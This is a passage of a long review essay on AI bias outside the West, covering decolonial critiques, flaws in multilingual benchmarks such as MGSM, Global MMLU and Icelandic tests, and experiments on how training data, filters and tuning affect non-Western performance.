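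The direction of cause can be equally hard to establish. Most of these writers hold that unequal power produces biased systems. *Postcolonial Differentials in Algorithmic Bias* (2023), a paper on Africa, argues the reverse, that biased algorithms lead to discrimination and thereby to a new form of colonialism. Each could cause the other in a loop, but then researchers have to show which came first in a given case.

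Mohamed and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They warn against grand historical narratives of injustice and against presuming to speak for the oppressed, and they recommend combining decolonial theory with economics and other disciplines. The better reply is to test narrower claims that could turn out false. If ethics dumping is common, companies are likely to try out risky products where the law is weak and move elsewhere when it tightens. If a lack of complaint channels matters, errors should last longer for people who have no way to complain.

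### What it asks of engineers

A second complaint is that the structural view makes engineers feel responsible but gives them little to do, though the texts contain more practical advice than this suggests. Selbst and colleagues turn their five traps into a checklist and advise engineers to ask first whether the situation calls for software at all (the solutionism trap). Engineers should then ask how the software will change the institution, whether it can accommodate disagreement about fairness, whether it suits the place where people will use it, and whether the analysis includes everyone who affects the outcome. In the bail example, before a court adopts the scores, a pilot study could show whether judges follow them.

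Sambasivan and colleagues list technical problems that few researchers had worked on, such as caste bias in language models, tests in Indian languages and methods for allocating college places under quotas. Mohamed and colleagues recommend datasheets, which record what a dataset contains and leaves out. They also describe how people affected by a system that scores toxic comments exposed its faults, and how its developers then documented improvements in later versions. Birhane says she does not reject AI in general, and praises a model that a Kenyan researcher and her team built to detect disease in cassava plants.

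Other remedies are beyond an engineer's control, which fits the structural view. Couldry and Mejias call for a new legal and regulatory order. Birhane acknowledges that proper consultation with vulnerable groups takes time and money, and often conflicts with a company's business model. An engineer who concludes that a product should not exist may be overruled, so the advice works best where a regulator, a customer or a court has reason to enforce it.

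### Who counts as the West?

Much of this literature contrasts the West with the Global South, and both labels are crude. For *Moving Beyond the Term “Global South” in AI Ethics and Policy*, a Stanford University brief, Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025) interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners about the term "Global South". They found that it lumps together very different countries, implies that these countries lag behind in AI and that their people do not understand technology, and presents them as a market for other countries' products. Several interviewees used the term anyway, because American and European readers and funders recognised it. An Ethiopian researcher in Europe said it improved the chances "of getting the attention of Westerners".

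Radiya-Dixit and Christin expect "Majority World", a common alternative to "Global South", to acquire the same associations, so changing the label would not help much. They recommend naming the specific region, country or community, and comparing places by a specific form of power, such as caste or the treatment of Indigenous peoples. Some defenders of the term "Global South" use it for marginalised people anywhere, including immigrants under surveillance in the United States. That definition fits two of the cases in *Decolonial AI*, predictive policing in New Orleans and child-welfare software aimed at Māori families in New Zealand. But applying the term to more places makes it less useful for explaining any of them.

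China fits the labels "Global North" and "Global South" especially badly. The usual definition places it in the Global South, yet as of December 2026 Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A South African interviewee at a government research organisation noted that China provides internet cables in Africa and said of the two countries, "their Global South and our Global South [are] not the same". Mohamed and colleagues had already quoted a 2017 forecast by the investor Kai-Fu Lee that most developing countries would become economically dependent on either China or the United States.

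If Western ownership were the main cause of bias, Chinese and American models should serve different groups of people badly. If the cause is the web text both depend on, they should share many weaknesses. On a broader version of the structural view, any distant and powerful developer neglects people who have little influence over it, so both should serve speakers of small African languages badly.

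Open weights complicate this last prediction. A university in Nairobi can adapt a downloaded model without asking the company that made it, and can keep its users' data local. This shifts real control to the university, but it still has no say over what went into pretraining, and it needs computing power and skilled staff to adapt and run the model.

If the broader version is right, repaired systems should keep failing people who have no say in their design, testing or use, even after scores on published tests have evened out. This prediction most clearly separates the structural view from its rival. The failures should be ones the tests do not cover, such as a welfare payment that stops without explanation. Where excluded people gain a say, their results should improve by more than extra data alone would explain. If developers who never consulted a community regularly served it as well as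 those who had, that would count heavily against the structural view.

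## Do standard benchmarks measure ability outside the West?

To test either view's predictions, researchers need to know how well AI works in different languages, and most of the evidence comes from benchmarks. A bad benchmark can show a false gap or hide a real one.

### What the tests cover

In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks. Many benchmarks bundle smaller tests, so they examined the 242 datasets inside them, which together cover 219 languages. They used an AI model to extract details from each benchmark's documentation, then checked its work by hand.

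Small languages appear to be well represented in the tests. About 65% of the languages included belong to the bottom two of Joshi and colleagues' six classes, and more come from sub-Saharan Africa (62) than from Europe (45). The main exception is Oceania, which has more than 1,400 living languages, of which the tests include two.

But few of these languages have been tested thoroughly. The auditors sorted the datasets into 15 types of task, such as translation, mathematics and coding. The ten best-resourced languages have tests for a median of 14 types, while the 160 languages in the bottom three classes typically have tests for one to three. The auditors also counted entries, each being one dataset in one language. For languages in the lowest class, more than half of the entries test translation or simple classification, such as deciding whether a comment is positive or negative, and only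 about 1% test whether a model can follow instructions. A good score in one of these languages is therefore little evidence that a chatbot could explain a tenancy agreement in it.

Safety tests, such as those that check whether a model produces abusive text, are rarer still. The auditors put the total at about 25 entries. That may be too low, because they also report that safety tests make up 7% of the entries for the best-resourced languages, which would be about 25 for those languages alone. Either way, low-resource languages have almost none.

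Of all entries, 56% are translated from English, 36% are native and 8% are partly adapted. Only 35% of datasets are translations, because one translated dataset usually supplies entries in many languages. Europe and East Asia rely on translation most, while sub-Saharan Africa has the highest share of native tests because projects built datasets for African languages from scratch. Poorer regions therefore do not always depend more on translation. But in the lowest class of languages, only about 20% of entries are native, compared with about 40% in the highest.

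Only 8 of the 51 benchmarks report who wrote, translated or labelled their questions, so readers of the other 43 cannot tell whose judgement decided what counted as a right answer. Seventeen of the 51 disclose what these annotators were paid.

Developers' own announcements do little to fill these gaps. Uppadhyay and colleagues read the documentation for 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found no multilingual test reported for 35% of them. Even the most popular multilingual tests appeared in only four of the 23.

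### How translation changes a question

One of those popular tests is MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems that professional translators put into ten languages. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) found that it is not an ideal test for comparing performance across languages, even though the sums are the same in each. They looked into why GPT-5 answered 97.6% of the questions correctly in English and 95.2% in Swahili but only 80.0% in French, although there is far more text to learn from in French than in Swahili.

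Some of the translations had changed the problem. The German version of a question about how many girls were *not* in the girl scouts omitted the "not". Another German translation changed the price of an orange from "5 less" than a watermelon to "5 times less". If the watermelon costs $10, this changes the right answer from $5 to $2, so a model that answers the German question correctly is marked wrong.

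The marking software caused at least as much trouble. It looked for a number in the model's answer and assumed English punctuation. In French text, 2.000 can mean two thousand, but the software read it as 2. It also failed to recognise Bengali numerals. Peter and colleagues corrected the questions and the software, and ran the test again:

| Model | Language | Original score (points behind English) | Corrected score (points behind English) |
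|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | French | 80.0 (17.6) | 98.4 (1.2) |
| GPT-5 | Swahili | 95.2 (2.4) | 98.4 (1.2) |
| Gemma 3 27B | Bengali | 45.2 (53.2) | 91.2 (8.8) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Swahili | 75.6 (22.0) | 81.2 (18.4) |

Almost all of GPT-5's French gap was measurement error. Correcting the number format accounted for about 10 points of the improvement, and correcting faulty questions accounted for 8.4. The remaining gap is three questions out of 250. But GPT-OSS 20B, a much smaller model from the same company, still trails by 18.4 points in Swahili after the corrections.

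The corrected scores may be slightly too high. Peter and colleagues looked for questions that most strong models got wrong, had an AI model translate them again, and repeated or reworded the question if the models still failed. This removes bad translations, but it could also remove a few sound questions that were just hard for models in that language. The best models now score close to 100% in every language, so the test can't show whether their scores would differ on harder problems.

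### American facts in 42 languages

Even a flawless translation of a benchmark does not change its subject matter. MMLU, one of the most widely used benchmarks, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, compiled from English-language sources. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (*Global MMLU*, 2024) took 50 questions from each subject and asked at least three people to judge each one. A question counted as culturally sensitive if answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect.

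By that definition, 792 of the 2,850 questions (28%) were culturally sensitive. Of the questions that required regional knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. One question asks when a seller's implied warranty arises under the UCC, the commercial code that governs sales in American states. A lawyer in Dakar has no reason to know the answer, and a model does not need it to help her.

Sometimes the answer key assumes one cultural setting. The questions in a section called Moral Scenarios are about which actions are wrong by "moral standards in the US", which at least makes the assumption visible. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026), a synthesis of more than 50 papers, points out that translated tests also carry over unstated assumptions about what schools teach and what counts as common knowledge.

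The 28% figure depends on how Singh and colleagues defined cultural or regional knowledge. Their guidelines included philosophical concepts, logical fallacies and imperial units, and a stricter definition would give a lower share. The share also varies by subject, from 68% in the humanities to 2 or 3% in science and technology. They sampled 50 questions from each subject, so small subjects affect the overall figure as much as large ones.

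Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models on all the sampled questions, and separately on the culturally sensitive and culturally neutral ones. In Spanish, the small Chinese model Qwen2.5 7B ranked one place higher on the neutral questions than on the full sample and three places lower on the sensitive ones, a four-place difference for someone choosing a model for Spanish speakers. Averaged over all the languages, 3.4 of the 14 models changed rank on the neutral questions and 5.7 on the sensitive ones. The ranks of large models changed less than those of mid-sized ones.

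Culture may not fully explain the changes in ranking. More than half of the sensitive questions came from the humanities, while 45% of the neutral ones came from science and technology. A model that is better at physics than at history would therefore also rank higher on the neutral questions than on the sensitive ones. In English, too, Qwen2.5 7B rose one place on the neutral questions and fell one on the sensitive ones. The sensitive set is also much smaller, so its rankings are less stable. The experiment clearly shows that the choice of questions affects which model ranks highest, but it is weaker evidence of how much any model knows about other cultures.

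Translated MMLU can provide little evidence of what a model knows about places outside the West. A model could answer every question correctly in Hausa and still know very little about northern Nigeria, because 86.5% of the questions that required knowledge of one culture concerned Western culture and 1.1% concerned African cultures.

### Unnatural wording and the Icelandic tests

Translations, especially those made by software, tend to contain sentences that no native speaker would write, which researchers call "translationese". In French, as one might expect, models generally did better on human translations of the sensitive questions than on machine translations. But in Yoruba, Singh and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored considerably higher on the machine-translated version. They suspect that much of the Yoruba these models learned from was itself machine-translated.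 If so, the machine-translated test overstates how well the models would understand a Yoruba speaker.

Bad translation also affects rich Western countries with small languages, such as Iceland. For *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026), three annotators trained in Icelandic linguistics checked samples from 12 Icelandic benchmarks. They marked each question as valid, flawed, or so badly flawed that it could affect the result.

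Three reviewers found no valid questions among 250 from a machine-translated Icelandic version of HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Fewer than 10% of the sampled questions from the Icelandic MMLU were valid, though the sample had only 28 questions. By contrast, the sample from WinoGrande, which people had translated and adapted to Iceland, had no severely flawed questions.

Individual mistakes in Icelandic tests show what goes wrong when nobody checks the questions. One science question consisted of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. Another asked why Nevada gets so little rain, which Icelandic children have little reason to learn. In a third, software that replaced foreign names with local ones had changed Louis Pasteur to "Louis Guðmundsson", removing the clue in the name. According to the Belebele paper, experts translated that reading test without software, but the correct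 answer to one question about places was given as *kalkúnn*, the bird turkey, instead of *Tyrkland*, the country Turkey.

A model that connects a mistranslation to the English word "turkey" may still pick the bird and get the mark. Peter and colleagues saw something similar in German, where a translator had written "Thursday" for "Tuesday" and most models guessed what the question meant. Such mistakes can raise a model's score in another language because it knows English.

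A test built from authentic text can still be flawed. ScaLA, a grammar test for several northern European languages, includes real Icelandic sentences with a word deleted or two neighbouring words swapped, which were intended to be ungrammatical. Some of these altered sentences were still grammatical. Only a sample of the Danish ones had been checked.

Ingimundarson and colleagues knew which tests were machine-translated when they judged them, and they agreed with each other only moderately on some tests, including MMLU. The leaderboard that hosts the Icelandic versions of HellaSwag and MMLU labels them unofficial and apparently does not publish their results. The study also did not measure whether the bad questions change how models rank, and a test may still rank models correctly even if a fifth of its questions are nonsense.

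### Marking answers by word overlap or by AI

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but people mostly ask chatbots for free text. Many benchmarks mark free text with scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words or short phrases an answer shares with a reference answer written beforehand. Researchers developed these scores largely for English, and Uppadhyay and colleagues warn that the scores can be poor measures of quality in languages that express more grammar within each word or have no standard spelling.

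Scoring answers by counting matching words can make a system look worse in Turkish than in English, even when it makes the same mistake in both. Suppose a question asks where the keys are, and the system answers "in my house" instead of "in our house". In English, two of the three words match. In Turkish, the expected answer is the single word *evimizde* and the system's answer is *evimde*, so nothing matches and the score is zero. Comparing letters instead of whole words reduces this problem.

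Increasingly, developers have another AI model grade the answers. An AI judge can accept an answer that is worded unexpectedly, and it costs far less than a panel of native speakers. But it needs to understand the language at least as well as the system it is grading. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite several studies from 2024 to 2026 finding that AI judges often disagree with human judges in multilingual settings, particularly in low-resource languages and on questions about local culture. Those studies used earlier judges, and newer models may agree with people more often. The concern still matters in practice for models such as Sarvam, which was trained on 22 Indian languages. The results reported for Sarvam came mainly from a new dataset with an AI judge, and few came from tests that would let outsiders compare it with other models.

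Multiple-choice tests have limits too, because a model cannot offer a plausible local answer that the test writer did not think of. Bagheri Nezhad describes research showing that open-ended and multiple-choice tests of cultural knowledge can lead to different conclusions.

### When test questions leak into training data

Benchmark questions are usually on the web, where developers gather their training text. A model trained on a question may have memorized the answer. Translation makes leaked questions harder to find. If the leaked copy is in English, a developer who searches the training data for the Telugu version will find nothing, yet the model may still use the memorized answer when asked in Telugu. A 2024 study cited by Uppadhyay and colleagues found that leaks do cross between languages in this way.

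The auditors also looked for leaks themselves, in seven open-weight models and nine datasets. They had an AI model paraphrase each question nine times and compared the tested models' performance on the original and the paraphrases. A model that does clearly better on the original wording was probably trained on it. The table gives the share of model-language pairs that looked suspicious on each of six datasets.

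| Test | Year of release | Suspicious combinations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X (do two sentences mean the same?) | 2019 | 67.9 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 2022 | 45.5 |
| AfriMGSM (the same in African languages) | 2024 | 21.0 |
| Global MMLU | 2024 | 1.7 |
| INCLUDE (local exams) | 2024 | 1.0 |
| MILU (Indian languages) | 2024 | 0.0 |

The method would flag up to about 5% of combinations by chance, so the last three figures are no evidence of a leak. The MGSM figure matters more, because Peter and colleagues found almost no remaining gap on that test for the best models. Some of those near-perfect scores could come from memorisation, although the two studies tested different models.

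Leaked test questions can also affect languages unequally. In a second check, models had to pick the original wording of a question from a set that included several near-copies. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. On MGSM, models chose correctly up to 44.0% of the time in English and 29.6% of the time on average in other languages. If more English questions leak, English scores rise more, and the measured gap between English and other languages is wider than the real one.

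This second check is less reliable than the first. An AI model wrote the near-copies, and in some low-resource languages they were so close to the original that no model could have told the two apart. Labelling the same 100 English questions with a different benchmark's name changed one model's result by 23 percentage points. Uppadhyay and colleagues therefore caution that low-resource languages may only appear to have fewer leaks. Three of the 23 model releases they examined reported checking for leaks, all with methods designed for English.

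### What would settle the question

Many of these faults do not distort scores in a consistent direction. A mistranslated question makes a model look worse, while a leaked question makes it look better. A question about American law may understate what a model can do for a lawyer in Dakar if the model knows Senegalese law, or overstate it if the model knows only American law. Raising or lowering every score by a standard amount would therefore not correct for all these faults.

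Researchers could separate the causes with matched tests of the same skill, some written in English and others written locally in the local language, with each test translated into the other language. The scores below are hypothetical.

| | Asked in English | Asked in Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the United States | 80% | 70% |
| Questions about Tamil Nadu | 50% | 60% |

A translated test uses only the top row, so it shows a gap of 10 points. But a person in Chennai mostly asks about Chennai and gets a right answer 60% of the time, compared with 80% for an American who asks about America, a gap of 20 points. The bottom row also shows that the model can answer some questions in Tamil that it cannot answer in English.

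*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) tests models in 31 languages. For each language, native speakers wrote 500 questions about topics of local interest from popular Wikipedia pages. Human translators then put the English questions into the other languages and the other questions into English. Eleven models from 2024 and early 2025 did badly. The best, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 34.4%, with a gap of almost 35 points between its best and worst languages. It also scored about 6 points higher on questions asked in the local language than on the same questions in English.

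For some languages, a model's scores on local and translated questions differed by up to 22 points. Scores on the local questions were higher in some languages and lower in others, so for the best models the average difference across languages was less than one point. Anyone who looked only at that average would miss these differences and conclude that translated tests work well.

The ranking of the models hardly depended on which questions Hupkes and Bogoychev used, which seems to contradict Singh and colleagues. This may be because the average scores of Hupkes and Bogoychev's models ranged widely, from 2.5% to 34.4%, whereas most of the rank changes in *Global MMLU* were by a single place. Hupkes and Bogoychev conclude that translated tests may be good enough for comparing models but are less suitable for deciding which languages need work, which is the use that matters for the dispute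 over global bias.

Their design does not rule out that questions about one place are harder than questions about another. To check this, people from each place would have to answer their own questions under the same conditions. If Tamils and Americans both scored 90% on their local sets, the remaining difference in the model's scores would come from the model, not the questions. *MultiLoKo* also covers only short factual answers, which the software accepts only if they match the expected answer exactly. Matched tests of reasoning, advice or letter-writing would need native speakers to mark at least a sample of the answers.

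Repeated tests of this kind would show whether a gap that closes on published, translated questions also closes on local ones. The two views lead to different predictions on this point.

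## Does building for Western benchmarks lower performance elsewhere?

A benchmark that leaves people out can hide a gap in performance, and it could also help cause one. A team planning a large model can train small models on several versions of the data, score them on its benchmarks and keep the version that produces the best scores. If those benchmarks contain no Swahili captions or photographs of Kenyan kitchens, discarding such data does not lower the scores. It may even raise them, because each discarded example makes room for one that is closer to what the benchmarks test.

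*Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues, 2024) describes this path for models that learn from pictures and their captions. About a third of the captions in a random web crawl are in English, but in several popular training datasets most are. Developers design the filters that select this data to raise scores on tests such as ImageNet, a standard test of whether a model can name the object in a photograph. About 53% of ImageNet's pictures come from the United States and Britain.

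Whether this harms anyone depends on how scores on the benchmark and scores elsewhere move together across the versions that a team is comparing. Roughly,

expected change elsewhere = slope × gain on the benchmark

A positive slope means people elsewhere also benefit from the team's choice, though perhaps by less. A slope of zero means the choice is no better or worse for them than a random one. Only a negative slope means the choice makes things worse for them. The same benchmark can have a positive slope when a team chooses between a small model and a large one, and a negative slope when it chooses which captions to keep.

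### ImageNet and photographs of people's homes

*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) compared 98 existing image models. It tested each on ImageNet, on ImageNet variants that include drawings and unusual backgrounds, and on Dollar Street and GeoDE, two collections of household objects photographed around the world.

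For every 10 points that models gained on ImageNet, they gained about 14 on the variants but only 5 on Dollar Street. Better models recognised more objects in both African and European homes, but accuracy on the European photographs rose almost twice as fast. The gap between the two regions more than tripled from the weakest models to the best.

Some widening of the regional gap is expected as models improve, because a model that recognises very little anywhere cannot have a large gap. On GeoDE, accuracy improved at similar rates across regions, and a model's ImageNet score did not predict its regional gap. The 98 models also differed in design, size and training data, so comparing them cannot show that a focus on ImageNet caused the gap on Dollar Street.

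Richards and colleagues then retrained only the last layer of one model on Dollar Street photographs. This layer turns the features the model has detected into a label. The gap between the model's best and worst regions fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points on other Dollar Street photographs, and from 4.9 to 1.6 points on GeoDE, which they had not used for retraining. The model could apparently already detect many of the features it needed, so at least some gaps of this kind can be reduced with fairly little retraining.

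### English-only and worldwide training data

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) describe a controlled experiment at Google DeepMind. They trained models to match pictures with captions, using three versions of one web collection. The first version kept only pictures with English captions, as the training data for several influential models had. The second kept pictures from the whole web with captions in their original languages, and the third used the same pictures as the second but with the captions machine-translated into English. They trained each model on 10 billion examples, and trained three models on each version to measure how much results varied by chance.

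| Test (% correct) | English only | Worldwide | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: name the object | **70.4** | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO: find a picture's caption | **59.3** | 55.8 | 54.0 |
| Dollar Street: name the household object | 48.5 | 48.8 | **50.0** |
| GeoDE: name the household object | 91.8 | 92.0 | **92.8** |
| Google Landmarks: name the landmark | 43.8 | 46.2 | **49.5** |

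A team that chose a model by its ImageNet or COCO score would pick the English-only model, which had the lowest average score on all three of the other tests. It mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for Toronto's CN Tower, for example. In this choice, a higher score on the Western benchmarks came with lower scores on the other tests. The models differed only in their training data, so the data caused the difference.

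The choice of data also affected poor households more than rich ones. The English-only model correctly named 29.9% of objects in homes earning up to $200 a month and 62.4% in the richest group, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated worldwide data, the gap was still 27.4 points.

The size of the effect varied a lot between tests. The gain on household objects was modest, and the untranslated worldwide data made no clear difference on Dollar Street. In a test of concepts chosen by speakers of five languages, translated worldwide data helped with Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin concepts but made little difference for Tamil and Swahili ones.

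A team can avoid part of the conflict by training on worldwide data first and English data last. Pouget and colleagues trained one model on translated worldwide data for five-sixths of the run and on English data for the rest. It scored 70.3% on ImageNet, practically the same as the English-only model, and 45.9% on landmarks, about two points higher. That landmark gain was less than half the gain from training only on worldwide data.

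A multilingual test might not have alerted the team. Crossmodal-3600 has pictures from 36 language regions, with captions by native speakers. When the captions were in English or translated into it, the three versions did not differ significantly. Pouget and colleagues looked at the pictures and concluded that tourists had probably taken most of those from non-Western countries. Of the 100 pictures from the Arab world, 12 showed cars.

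### A hundred billion pictures

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers then tested whether a much larger collection would help. They gathered 100 billion captioned pictures and drew random samples of 10 billion and 1 billion. They trained every model on 100 billion examples in total, so training on the 10 billion sample used each picture ten times. The models therefore used the same amount of computing and differed only in the number of distinct pictures in their training data.

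Increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion pictures made no significant difference on the Western-centred tests. The largest model's error rate on ImageNet fell from 25.6% to 24.9%, and on some other tests it rose slightly. But a mid-sized model's accuracy at identifying which country a Dollar Street photograph came from rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. A team that looked only at the Western-centred tests would have concluded that the extra 90 billion pictures were hardly worth collecting.

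Locating a photograph is a different task from recognising what is in it, and someone who wants help identifying a stove gains little from a model that can identify the country it is in. The largest model's error rate in naming the objects in Dollar Street fell by only 1.2 points, from 48.6% to 47.4%. The gap between income groups barely moved, going from 33.0 to 32.1 points for the largest model and from 29.8 to 30.4 for the mid-sized one. Wang and colleagues report that more data reduced disparities, but their results for regions in GeoDE support this better than their results for income. The modest effect is not surprising, because the smaller collections were random samples of the largest one and so had the same mix of languages and places.

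In a separate experiment, the researchers changed that mix. Bengali, Filipino, Hindi, Hebrew, Maori, Swahili and Telugu together made up about 0.8% of the collection. The researchers raised each of the seven to 1% of the training examples and left the other 93% as before. This meant repeating Hindi examples about four times as often and Maori examples about a thousand times as often. In these models, results improved for the seven languages as a group and fell slightly for widely used languages, while the average over all languages rose.

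### What a picture filter throws away

Wang and colleagues also tested quality filters, which discard pictures whose captions don't seem to match. One common filter, OpenAI's CLIP, scores how well a caption fits a picture. CLIP was trained on English captions, so it may give a low score to an accurate caption about something rarely mentioned in them. Nguyen and colleagues give the examples of *kiji*, Japan's national bird, and *yalı*, a traditional Turkish waterside house. Neither would be among the English examples that CLIP scores highest.

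To isolate the effect of filtering, Wang and colleagues compared 5 billion English examples selected by CLIP with 5 billion English examples drawn at random. The CLIP selection did best on Western-centred tests but worse than the random sample on tests of cultural diversity. Since both sets were in English, the loss did not come from removing other languages. A different filter that the researchers trained on multilingual web data also did worse than the random sample on cultural diversity, so replacing CLIP with a more multilingual filter may not be enough.

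### When worldwide data also helps in English

More diverse data does not always lower scores on Western tests. Nguyen and colleagues started with 128 million pictures from the web and translated all the captions into English before applying a quality filter, which gave pictures with non-English captions a fairer chance of selection.

| Training data | ImageNet (%) | GeoDE, worst region (%) |
|---|---|---|
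| English captions only, filtered | 28.3 | 66.6 |
| All captions, filtered before translation | 31.6 | 68.8 |
| All captions, filtered after translation | 32.9 | 70.9 |
| The two all-caption sets combined | **33.6** | **72.5** |

Here, the data that did best on ImageNet also did best in the worst-served region. Filtering the pictures after translating their captions, instead of before, raised accuracy in every region of GeoDE, with the largest gain, 5.5 points, in Africa. When the researchers kept the pictures chosen before translation and only translated their captions, the ImageNet score fell to 30.4%, so the benefit came from the extra pictures chosen after translation.

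This appears to contradict *No Filter*, in which worldwide data lowered ImageNet scores. The amount of English data available may explain the difference. Nguyen and colleagues had only 16 million English examples left after filtering, so good foreign examples were valuable. Google's researchers had enough English data to fill a training run of 10 billion examples. Neither team tested this explanation. If it is right, the trade-off between Western and other scores should be greatest for the largest developers, which have the most English data.

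### Quality filters for text

Language models are also trained on similarly filtered text, but the evidence that this causes harm is weaker. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) tested whether selecting text by an English standard of quality reduces models' knowledge of other places. They translated about 5 million web documents from 100 languages into English and scored them with filters built for English, one of which rates how educational a text is. They then trained a small network to predict those scores from the original text, and used it to keep the highest-scoring 10% of documents in each language.

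The adapted filters worked about as well as an earlier, native filter that had learned from examples in each language. Models with 1 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) averaged 41.4% on nine tests with the adapted educational filter, 41.2% with the native filter, and 38.5% with text that had passed only simple cleaning rules. Both filters also did slightly better than the simple rules on INCLUDE, which uses local exam questions. On a test of cultural knowledge, models with 8 billion parameters scored 61.6% with the adapted filter and 61.4% with the native one. The score dropped to 59.3% when the small network had learned only from English documents, so seeing other languages seems to have helped.

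These results are limited evidence against the idea that any filter with an English origin must harm everyone else. The method keeps 10% of every language, so it cannot remove a language entirely, as an English-only caption filter does. The 8-billion-parameter models had already been trained on 9.5 trillion tokens before the researchers added 63 billion filtered ones, less than 1% of the total. The closer comparison on INCLUDE covered only Chinese, Japanese, French and Portuguese. Sabolčec and colleagues conclude only that adapting a filter adds no bias if the original filter had none.

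A benchmark could do more harm by influencing how much training text a developer includes in each language. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated the language mix behind several open-weight models by having each one generate 100,000 random texts. The estimated share of English was much higher than in Common Crawl. Across models, scores on mathematics and general knowledge tests translated from English into Japanese rose with the total computing spent on training, whatever the language of the training text. Scores on tests of Japanese culture rose with the computing spent on Japanese text.

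The two kinds of test can therefore favour different models. Qwen2.5 32B, a Chinese model, scored 61.2% on a translated knowledge test and 26.8% on questions about Japan. Sarashina2.2 3B, which has about a tenth as many parameters but was trained on a lot of Japanese text, scored 30.2% on the first test and 52.0% on the second. Takase and Honda conclude that developers who aim only at translated tests have little reason to add much text in other languages. Their evidence is a correlation across models from different companies, with a fair amount of scatter, and covers one well-resourced language. It shows that the incentive exists but doesn't show that developers acted on it.

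### How tuning changes the gaps

After pretraining, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and then preference tuning. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families before and after these stages.

One test used transcripts of a game in which one player gives clues to a secret word and the other guesses it. The models had to guess the word from conversations between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English. Before tuning, they guessed correctly about 5 to 8% of the time, and the dialects differed by about one point. Supervised fine-tuning of one Mistral model helped most with American English, raising accuracy by 29.3 points, compared with 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English. Across the models, the largest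 gap between dialects after tuning was 17.1 points. The untuned models may already have understood American English better, but their accuracy was too low to show much of a gap.

The results for other languages were more encouraging. The chatbot Tülu improved in all nine languages of a reading test and in six of nine on a test of finding answers in a passage. Its developers intended it for English, but 13.1% of its example answers were not in English. Zephyr's examples were 99.9% English, and it got significantly worse in six of the nine languages on the second test. Every chatbot got worse in Bengali on that test, and Tülu's data had only 71 Bengali examples. A little multilingual data may therefore help considerably, though Tülu still improved most in English on the reading test.

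Tuning also changed the opinions that models expressed. Ryan and colleagues used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. Before tuning, all the models agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans, and afterwards they agreed more with Americans. Agreement with Germans and Australians, relative to Americans, did not change significantly.

Ryan and colleagues used models that others had already tuned, and say they could not test the effect of any single change. The link between multilingual examples and better multilingual scores is plausible, but the chatbots differed in other ways too. The study also did not examine whether anyone chose the tuning data because of a benchmark.

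### Models that score answers

Preference tuning often relies on a reward model, which imitates raters by scoring the chatbot's answers. The reward model can pick up the leanings of the people or AI models whose comparisons it learned from. Ryan and colleagues gave one reward model, Starling, 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. On average it scored the United States above every other country except Morocco. Its ranking of the countries that Gallup had asked Americans about in 2017 closely matched the Americans' ranking (correlation 0.93).

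Yet the chatbot tuned with Starling did not adopt this ranking, and its preferences among countries stayed close to those of the model it was built on. Ryan and colleagues suggest that a reward model has little influence on subjects that do not come up during tuning. A biased reward model is therefore a sign that the chatbot may be biased, but researchers still have to test the chatbot to find out.

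*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that seven open reward models that had done well on a standard benchmark consistently favoured some groups' opinions over others. On questions from US surveys, their preferences were closest to the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education. Instructing them to answer as a member of a particular group made little difference. A reward model can therefore score well on a benchmark and still have skewed opinions, though "Western" is too broad a name for this skew. Elle did not use the reward models to tune chatbots, so the effect on users is unknown.

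*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of benchmark selection in text. The researchers used each of 17 reward models to tune the same 8-billion-parameter language model, then checked whether a reward model's benchmark score predicted the tuned model's performance on tests of cultural knowledge. Scores on a benchmark translated from English explained less than 10% of the variation in performance, a relationship that was not statistically significant. Scores on the researchers' own benchmark, which covers ten cultures, explained more than 60%.

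Here the slope for the translated benchmark is close to zero. A team that used it to choose a reward model would not, on average, make the chatbot worse at local knowledge, but would miss a chance to improve it. The new benchmark's advantage may come partly from its design, since Zhang and colleagues made it to resemble the later tests. It also includes no South Asian or sub-Saharan African language.

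### The missing experiment

The most direct evidence of harm comes from experiments on models that match pictures with captions. The largest of these models had about 600 million parameters, making it far smaller than current chatbots. When researchers held everything else equal, data that raised the models' Western scores lowered non-Western ones. For language models, experiments with quality filters found no such harm, and the evidence about tuning and each language's share of the training data is correlational. None of these researchers followed the whole path from a developer's choice of benchmark to the results for people elsewhere.

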